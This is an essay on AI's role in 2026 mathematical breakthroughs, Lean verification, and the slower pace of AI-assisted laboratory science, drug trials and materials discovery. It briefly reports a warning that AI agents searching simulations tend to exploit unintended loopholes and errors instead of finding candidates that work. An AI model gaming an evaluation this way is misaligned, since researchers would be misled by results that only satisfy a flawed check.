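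People check proofs far more slowly than computers do. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a long proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, and after about four years the referees said they were 99 per cent certain of it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines of code, and volunteers certified it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they confirmed: the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code runs without errors, it proves that exact statement, and it does not exploit a flaw in Lean. They checked the last point with several independently written programs.

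The formal statement needs human attention most. If someone defined "smooth flow" so badly that no flow qualified, Lean would accept any claim about smooth flows. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about errors of this kind than about bugs in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof of the September result does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still stands, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one, but readers can't assume that Lean has checked the paper's argument. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of several AI results without a Lean certificate that had needed retraction, but of none with a certificate.

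Readers now scrutinize ordinary written proofs faster too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

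### Who did what in the Riemann proof

In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis is that all the points in an infinite set, the zeros of a certain function, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and Anthropic reports that Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

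*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the final proof. The account starts from a result that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge saw that two very different ideas worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and worked out what the corresponding situation would be in the full one. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument uses a chain of transformations, and Claude proposed making it far longer than a mathematician would normally consider. They then put the whole proof into Lean.

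Current AI does not always need a mathematician's guidance to produce new results. Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm without human input, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may well have required such guidance. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months.

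### Are breakthroughs in mathematics now routine?

Large results certainly come often, though how often depends on what one counts. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, accuses OpenAI of spreading its 372 results thinly over 719 documents and regards the release as normal progress for current technology. One independent source is a public table of the largest known networks in which no point has more than a set number of links and any two points are within a set number of steps. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of its 126 entries. He cautions that older updates are incompletely recorded and that the table does not show how much of the burst came from AI.

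The field does much worse on predictability. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a Riemann proof in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that some of those forecasts were out of date, but nobody seems to have been close. Gasarch, a computer scientist, thought in January that the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years from being resolved. Specialists had also assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so they were wrong about the answer as well as the date. Success on one famous problem also doesn't show which will be solved next. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems and failed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

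The total number of results may be easier to forecast than any single result. If OpenAI gave the same model another 4,000 problems of similar difficulty, it could expect roughly another 370 results. But each new model changes the success rate, and nobody has yet shown how to predict the size of the change.

Luck seems to matter less than it did. On the same day, two companies proved that VP and VNP differ, with somewhat different bounds. This suggests that such a problem becomes solvable once models reach a certain ability, regardless of who asks. However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because rivals hurry to publish when they hear rumours. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone for that reason.

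Many results no longer require talent either, if a single prompt is enough. Huiberts says that ordinary ChatGPT users had already found some of the October results and were writing them up. But the strongest models are internal to companies, so for the hardest problems, access to a company's computers has partly replaced talent as the scarce requirement. Posing the 4,000 problems also took talent.

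### The dispute over P versus NP

Experts disagree about how soon anyone will settle whether P = NP, the most important open problem in computer science, and the timing is hard to forecast. In late November Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, also believes that P and NP differ, but he sees no good approach and repeats an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

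Aaronson's side can point to VP versus VNP, which researchers have treated as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. But its setting is simpler, because programs may only add and multiply. For the full problem, researchers have proved that whole families of methods cannot work. Gasarch's example uses imaginary "oracles", devices that answer certain hard questions instantly. If every computer could consult one, P would equal NP for some oracles but not for others. Many standard arguments would work equally well with any oracle, so they cannot settle the question.

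Few people saw a good approach to the Riemann hypothesis a year ago either, so Fortnow's reason is weaker than it once was, though that doesn't mean a proof is imminent. Within a week, traders in one prediction market raised their estimate of the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5 per cent to over 50 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks 5 per cent was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

### How mathematicians have responded

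*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, so the survey largely misses the effect of OpenAI's big release and everything after it. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond.

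The computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years of his doctorate on one of the ten problems OpenAI solved in August. Yuen (2026) reports "a complicated mix of feelings" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Despite the limit on papers per author, submissions doubled from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on the public list for 2027 in November. The videos may do more to show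 who understands the work, but reviewers have to find time to watch them.

Universities face the same difficulty when they hire. A group of theorists has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The Harvard CMSA summit organizers' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) records a meeting of 32 mathematicians who discussed, among other things, how to evaluate research and whether to build their own open-source tools.

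### Does understanding keep up?

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results released on 20 November by how well people have understood them. The first, about fluids without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, on Navier–Stokes without an outside force, has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The third, a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, came only as Lean code. The Unique Games proof came with a paper. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics and cited earlier research without explaining why it applied.

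AI is also helping people to catch up. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and Claude gave Fortnow a clearer version of the Unique Games proof when he asked for one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) follows the same process for Riemann. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof's 17 million lines to about 76,000 in five days. Much of the original length was unnecessary, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge has admitted making no effort to keep it short. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Aaronson expects people to need years to absorb the ideas fully.

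Some benefits can come before anyone understands the proof. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those now hold without the assumption. But someone has to understand a new method before using it elsewhere. Five days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. People often invent new methods while working on a famous problem, and they may stop working on it once they know the answer.

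Tao's warning assumes that the next advances have to come from people. A result from OpenAI's release helped Alpöge and Claude reach the Riemann proof six weeks later, which suggests that AI results can already lead quickly to further ones, though a mathematician made the connection. If AI systems become able to make such connections reliably by themselves, mathematics could keep advancing while human understanding falls further behind. Whether people would still call that mathematics depends partly on what the subject is for. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics could be "solved", as many say chess has been, while Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, considers it too narrow to see mathematicians as only proving theorems.

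### What changes outside mathematics

Most of these results have changed nothing in daily life, and many probably never will. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know where their methods fail, so Tao did not expect a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to transform their work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, makes a similar point about a result from early November that settled a question he helped pose in 2009. The result rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted, and it does not change how anyone builds a quantum computer. Theorems about what is impossible, such as the one on unique games, are useful mainly because they save people from searching for methods that don't exist.

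Cryptography is an exception because its security rests on the assumption that certain calculations are too hard to carry out. A better way of calculating can therefore make a system unsafe without any new device, factory or trial. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless now plan to move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

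## Laboratory science and medicine

A new algorithm can be run immediately, and a computer can check the proof that it is correct. But a chemist who has designed a drug still has to make it and test it on cells, animals and people, and most candidates fail along the way. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describe biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Cheap reasoning doesn't automatically make these tests faster, less expensive or more informative.

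### Slow tests and noisy answers

Some experiments have to wait for cells to grow. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a million copies of one altered cell takes nearly three weeks. Other fields depend on scarce materials or machines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the rare earths in strong magnets, as well as particle physics facilities, which take years to build and which many teams compete to use.

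Results are also noisy, because patients, cells and samples differ from each other. A rule of thumb gives the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups, one taking the drug and one not:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread ÷ effect)²

The effect is the average difference the drug makes, and the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points and the spread is 15, a trial needs 144 patients per group to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the drug lowers it by only 2.5 points and the spread is the same, the trial needs 576 per group.

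Tomašev and colleagues point out that a new drug has to improve on a growing number of existing ones, which makes its advantage harder to demonstrate. By the rule of thumb, halving that advantage quadruples the size of the trial. Trials are a major reason the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug doubled about every nine years for decades, a trend economists call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). One widely used estimate of the cost is $2.6 billion per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed.

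Noise also makes a large number of new hypotheses less useful. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Its tests confirm 80 per cent of the true hypotheses and 5 per cent of the false ones, so it gets 8 real discoveries and 4 or 5 false ones. With AI, it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and gets 16 real discoveries and 49 false ones. Repeating the 65 positive tests would remove nearly all the errors, but the laboratory would still have to run the original 1,000 tests first. Mathematicians who use Lean avoid this problem because Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof.

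### How much faster a project can go

Suppose AI speeds up the reasoning in a project but not the tests. A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent on reasoning before AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes that reasoning. Reasoning includes reading, planning, calculating and writing.

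| Share of time spent on reasoning (f) | Reasoning 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If reasoning took up 60 per cent of a project's time, making the reasoning 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves little extra time, because tests already take up most of what remains. A project can go ten times as fast overall only if reasoning took up at least 90 per cent of its time. The table therefore makes the forecast of a century of progress in a decade look doubtful, at least outside mathematics and computing.

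However, the formula describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a field completes. While one experiment runs, an AI system can plan the next ten. Laboratories that run ten times as many projects in parallel get results ten times as often, even if each project takes as long as before. Running more projects requires more benches, instruments and technicians. If AI produces more proposals without this added capacity, the queue grows and individual projects take longer.

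The formula also assumes that a project needs as many tests as before. AI may choose experiments better, or replace some of them with simulations. Suppose this cuts the time spent on tests by a factor of k:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f)/k + f/s)

With f at 0.6 and s at 100, raising k from 1 to 2 increases the speed-up from 2.5 to 4.9, and raising it to 5 increases the speed-up to nearly 12. Once reasoning is this fast, wasting fewer experiments speeds up research far more than making reasoning even faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design much better experiments, so their forecast depends on a large k.

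### Can AI choose better experiments?

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two drugs, and Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, chose three. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that neither of Peltz's choices helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30 per cent of the time.

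Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that both systems did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months. This is a gain in s, but it shows little about k unless someone also counts the experiments that the systems' suggestions saved.

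Protein design provides better evidence. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that engineers have historically needed months for each target, and that according to Anthropic only 10 to 15 per cent of designs typically work. Two outside companies made and tested Claude's designs, and this work still took weeks.

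Some of the targets came from design contests, and in four of the six contests Claude had access to the human entries. Anthropic had told it not to start from existing binders, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, but withholding the entries would have been a stronger safeguard. Even so, binder design now nearly passes all three tests of routine discovery. It succeeds often, takes a fairly predictable time and no longer requires a specialist. But like finding a protein's structure, it is a single type of problem that researchers face repeatedly.

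AI does worse at noticing that a new question is needed. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) set AI models to find the law behind a simulated system with three variables. The models preferred simple equations and measured where rival equations disagreed. These habits are sensible, but together they made the models prone to missing effects that show up only in a range nobody has measured. The rival equations may all leave out such an effect and so agree about that range, which leaves no apparent reason to measure there. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three points across the range of one variable. It could explain an anomaly once it had seen one, but it did not reliably look for anomalies.

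In that experiment, the problem is easy to fix by spreading early measurements across the wide gaps. This is harder in a real laboratory, where an experiment may have thousands of variables and each measurement costs money. DeBardeleben suggests that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work. Otherwise, an efficient system may use all its capacity to refine one mistaken view.

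### What scientists report

The broadest evidence on how AI affects scientific work comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The researchers used software to pick out scientific work from about 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised AI models such as AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

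Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost 7 hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Scientists used chatbots mainly for analysis, programming and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in a particular field.

Among the scientists who saved time with AI, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A scientist who saves 7 hours in a 40-hour week and spends a quarter of that time checking does the same work in just under 35 hours, or about 1.15 times as fast. The share spent on checking was highest in health and life sciences, where Gamble points out that the check is often a laboratory experiment.

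About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The formula predicts these results. However, the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, and a backlog of weak ones would do science little harm.

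Most scientists also said that AI gave them more insights from other disciplines and made their fields more ambitious, yet about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both can be true, because a tool that speeds up well-defined work also makes that work more tempting. If the shift towards safer projects lasts, AI could increase the number of results while making breakthroughs a smaller share of them.

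All these answers are scientists' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down. The survey also recruited people through online panels, so Hall warns that it may include too many frequent AI users. Both problems would tend to exaggerate the benefits.

### Who discovered the new enzyme system?

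The best-known recent case in biology is an enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found, though scientists disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented it on 23 September as an early result from the company's new laboratory. The agents spent about 21 hours examining DNA from viruses that infect bacteria. They noticed repeated sequences beside the gene for a known enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. CRISPR also contains repeats, hence the comparison.

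Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. The agents ran the first search without intervention and wrote reports for human reviewers. People then directed further analysis, with Claude writing and running the code, and did all the laboratory work. The researchers have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or what it does for the virus.

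Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published its findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude, and that Mestre worries Anthropic trained later models on it. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and knows of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence settles the matter.

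Other biologists object that the result is not very important. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the hard part is working out what they do and turning that into something useful. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

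If Claude found the pattern independently, the result is evidence of its ability, even though Mestre's team saw the pattern first. In a day, it would have found something that specialists considered worth years of study. If information leaked from the team's conversations, the case would be much weaker evidence.

A similar doubt applies to another famous case. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They found that pieces of DNA move between species by using tails taken from viruses. Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first of five within two days, before the team had published it. But Co-Scientist had a 2023 paper in which the same team showed that these pieces of DNA take viral tails. The AI made the final connection, which is valuable, but it did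 not replace those years of work, because the team's earlier experiments had supplied much of the answer.

Anthropic's laboratory has since determined the first three-dimensional structure of a vault, a large hollow particle, from cells without a nucleus. Anthropic says that Claude helped at each step. This claim is more modest than the one about the enzymes, and it probably better describes how most laboratories will use AI for now.

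### From molecule to medicine

Anthropic makes broader claims about drug development in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, which describes its work with six organisations and its own drug programmes. Long Yue's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises the results. The table shows the most specific results. CAR-T therapy reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and IgE is the antibody behind many allergic reactions.

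| Organisation | Task | Reported result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Make CAR-T therapy work on solid tumours | A design 70% shorter than the standard one gave cells about ten times as many receptors | Cells |
| Divergence Labs | Remove IgE from immune cells to treat food allergy | Of about 35,000 designs, early screening found 20 that removed IgE, 3 of them better than the standard drug | Early screening |
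| BigHat Biosciences | Improve existing drug candidates | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks; the best bound more than ten times as strongly | Laboratory tests |
| Mithril Medicine, now part of Anthropic | Treat a rare childhood muscular dystrophy | From idea to encouraging early results in under 18 months | Mice |
| Enveda | Check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Human review time fell from over 25 hours to under 3 | Office work |

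None of these results comes from a patient, and Anthropic expects to be ready for its first human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. The company chose the cases and sells the model. There was no similar team working without Claude for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the progress was due to AI.

The gains in paperwork may be the most convincing. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75 per cent of their time on documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in the test documents, and 7 that they had missed. It also drafted a regulatory document in 4 hours, a job that usually takes about three months. Paperwork counts as reasoning in the formula, so f may be larger in drug development than someone picturing a chemist at a bench would expect.

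Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial that Insilico published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlapped. The result justified a larger trial but did not prove that the drug works.

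In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 to late 2030.

Insilico took about 18 months, ending in early 2021, to get from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests. That stage usually takes three years or more. If approval comes in 2030, the whole process will have taken about 11 years, perhaps two fewer than it would have without AI. Even if the design stage had taken no time, the process would have been only about 1.2 times as fast. Trials for this disease usually follow each patient for a year, because the scarring progresses slowly and varies between patients.

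AI could have a much larger effect by picking drugs that succeed. If it raised the share that get through human trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although none would arrive sooner. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules in trials up to the end of 2023 passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of ordinary candidates. Only about 40 per cent passed Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, a rate similar to that of other drugs. Only about ten molecules had completed Phase 2 by then, so the Phase 2 figure could easily change. If it holds up, AI can design safe molecules but can't yet predict which proteins drugs should target.

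### The laboratory that ran itself

Materials science seems better suited to automation, because new ceramics don't have to be tested on patients. The best-documented case, from 2023, is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray patterns of the products, while software chose the recipes and interpreted the patterns. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

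Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element occupied its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar atoms often share positions at random, and the result is often a compound chemists already know. The two arrangements can give nearly identical X-ray patterns, and the software had not distinguished them reliably. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the demonstration that robots could make the compounds.

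The robots worked quickly, so verification was the weak step. The same problem affects GNoME's much longer list of predicted crystals. Tomašev and colleagues note that confirming each one takes computationally intensive calculations, then synthesis and measurement. Even a confirmed crystal has to be useful, and stable and cheap enough to manufacture.

### Robots and simulations

A robotic laboratory can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician, and run many tests side by side. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's binders, has built such a laboratory for proteins. People or AI agents submit a sequence online, and machines make and measure the protein. Users no longer need a laboratory of their own, and the number of tests can increase greatly.

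Automation helps much less with a series of tests in which each depends on the one before, because cells don't grow faster when a robot handles them. James Zou of Stanford, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised, and least where science depends on fieldwork or unique observations.

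Money is another limit. Google DeepMind cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network of automated facilities. That is under 4 per cent of the estimated cost of developing one drug. It argues for centralised facilities that outside scientists can book, because few institutions could afford their own. Google DeepMind would also benefit, because it sells AI to the scientists who would use these facilities.

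Simulation can replace some tests altogether, as AlphaFold has for many protein structures. More often, it filters the candidates for testing. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate materials are good, and a simulation correctly classifies 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It keeps 9 good materials and 999 bad ones, so the laboratory has to test only 1,008 but misses one good material. In the formula, k is almost 10.

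The filter becomes dangerous if an AI system searches for whatever scores best in the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding unintended loopholes, so the top candidates may be those that exploit errors in the simulation rather than those that work. Scientists also need measurements to know where they can trust a simulation. Simulations of the living body are the weakest, because scientists do not know all the processes they would have to include.

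An AI system could search millions of old medical records for signs that a drug for one disease also helps against another. These records can suggest which drugs to try, but researchers still need a trial to find out whether a drug caused the improvement, because patients who took it may have differed from those who did not, for example by being richer or less ill.

### Faster trials

Clinical trials can go much faster than usual. In March 2020 British doctors started the RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19, with a procedure simple enough for busy hospitals across the country to follow. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Good organisation and the nature of the disease both made this speed possible. Thousands of patients arrived within weeks, and doctors knew within a month whether each had survived. Even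 the best-organised trial could not get an answer that quickly about a treatment for lung scarring that develops slowly.

Researchers can shorten trials for slow diseases by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting to see who recovers. But a treatment can improve the sign and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A trial then showed that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. AI may find more reliable early signs, but researchers can confirm them only with trials long enough to measure the real outcome.

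Regulators can review drugs faster. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began offering decisions on selected drugs in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. For a drug like rentosertib, that would save less than a year out of about eleven. Starting one trial phase before the previous one has ended could save more time, but the company would risk more money, and more patients might take a drug that turns out to be harmful.

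The supply of volunteers is harder to increase. Trials already run late or end early because they cannot recruit enough people, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AI could make this worse. If it designs treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to draw on. AI can help hospitals find suitable people, but some will still decline to take part. Narrower treatments may partly make up for the smaller pool if they work much better in the right patients, since by the rule of thumb a trial needs only a quarter as many people when the effect is twice as large.

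### The Genesis Mission

The most ambitious government programme in this area is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, plans to combine AI with the supercomputers, data and experimental facilities of its national laboratories and to open them to universities and AI companies.

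Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, American research productivity has been falling by about 5 per cent a year. Another decade at that rate would leave it at 60 per cent of today's level. To reach twice today's level, the mission and AI's other contributions would have to make research about 3.3 times as productive as it would otherwise be. The target is much easier to reach if productivity means results per researcher, because AI adds results without adding people.

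By the speed-up formula, if half of a project's time went on reasoning and AI makes that half 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes about twice as fast. Many projects could therefore reach the mission's target without faster experiments. But a whole country can reach it only if its laboratories can handle twice as many projects a year. Connecting facilities to AI may help people use them better, for instance by filling idle hours and ruling out hopeless experiments in advance. Once an X-ray source or a reactor is fully booked, the country has to build another to run more experiments, which usually takes years.

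## Is enough left to find, and can AI open new fields?

Cheap research labour speeds up discovery only while there are things left to discover. Lagrange thought that there was only one system of the world to find and that Newton had already found it. The physicist Richard Feynman later compared finding the laws of nature to discovering America, which could happen only once. If they were right, AI might bring science closer to its end and make breakthroughs routine only briefly, if at all.

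### The case that discovery is finite

In *The End of Science* (1996), Horgan argued that scientists already knew in outline how the universe expanded from a hot beginning, how species evolve, how DNA carries heredity and how matter behaves on the smallest scales. He expected later work to fill in details, and thought physicists who tried to go deeper would end up with theories that no experiment could test.

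Physics since then has partly borne him out. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel prize by 2020 for a theory uniting all the forces of nature, and Horgan won. The Higgs boson and gravitational waves, two of the most celebrated findings of the 2010s, confirmed decades-old theories. The main exception came in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which they still can't explain.

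People have declared physics nearly complete before. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of its main principles seemed firmly established and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Röntgen found X-rays the following year. Michelson's mistake means that a feeling of completeness is poor evidence that little is left to find, though it doesn't prove Horgan wrong.

Even a complete set of laws would leave most of science undone. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, points out that someone who knows the rules of a system may still not know how it will behave. Newton published his laws in 1687, and Lagrange later studied whether they keep the planets in stable orbits. Astronomers had no good answer until 2009, when they simulated the solar system about 2,500 times. In roughly 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became unstable within five billion years. Wolfram calls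 the obstacle computational irreducibility, which means that the behaviour of some systems can be found only by following the rules step by step. This leaves science with more questions to answer, but it also limits AI, which cannot skip the steps either.

Biology, chemistry and materials science consist largely of such questions. Physicists have known the equations for atoms and electrons since the 1920s, but knowing them did not reveal which molecules would cure tuberculosis. Horgan could therefore be right about fundamental laws while centuries of useful discoveries remain.

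### Changes that can happen only once

Gordon applies the argument to living standards instead of knowledge. He points out that a car of 2016 resembles one from 1950 far more than the 1950 car resembled a horse and buggy. In an earlier paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he explained why such a leap doesn't recur. A household can stop carrying water only once, and travellers can go from the speed of a horse to that of a jet only once.

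Progress in percentage terms could continue for ever and still matter less each time. On a 900-kilometre journey, a horse averaging 10 kilometres an hour needs 90 hours of travel. A train at 100 kilometres an hour saves 81 of those hours, and an airliner at 900 saves another 8. An aircraft ten times faster than the airliner would save only 54 minutes more. Similarly, medicine cannot repeat the great fall in American infant deaths, because so few are left to prevent.

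Horgan's claim about knowledge and Gordon's claim about living standards can be true or false independently. Mathematicians could keep proving deep theorems forever without changing how people live, and people in a village that gets piped water will live much better without anyone discovering anything. If Horgan is right and Gordon is wrong, AI could still bring a century's worth of better medicines and materials. If Gordon is right and Horgan is wrong, discoveries could become far more frequent without improving living standards as much as in 1870–1970.

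Gordon's argument that an advance can happen only once applies to each need separately, so its strength depends on how many needs people have already met. A cure for dementia would also happen only once, but it hasn't happened yet. Nor has anyone slowed ageing much, or built a machine that cleans a house and looks after a frail parent. In 2016 Gordon saw no reason to expect the next inventions to match those from before 1970, but that is a judgement about what people are likely to invent, and the fact that each advance happens only once can't show whether it is right.

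### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman offered a reason for optimism in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Most inventions combine things that already exist, as the turbojet combined a compressor, a burner and a turbine. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, each discovery adds material for others:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

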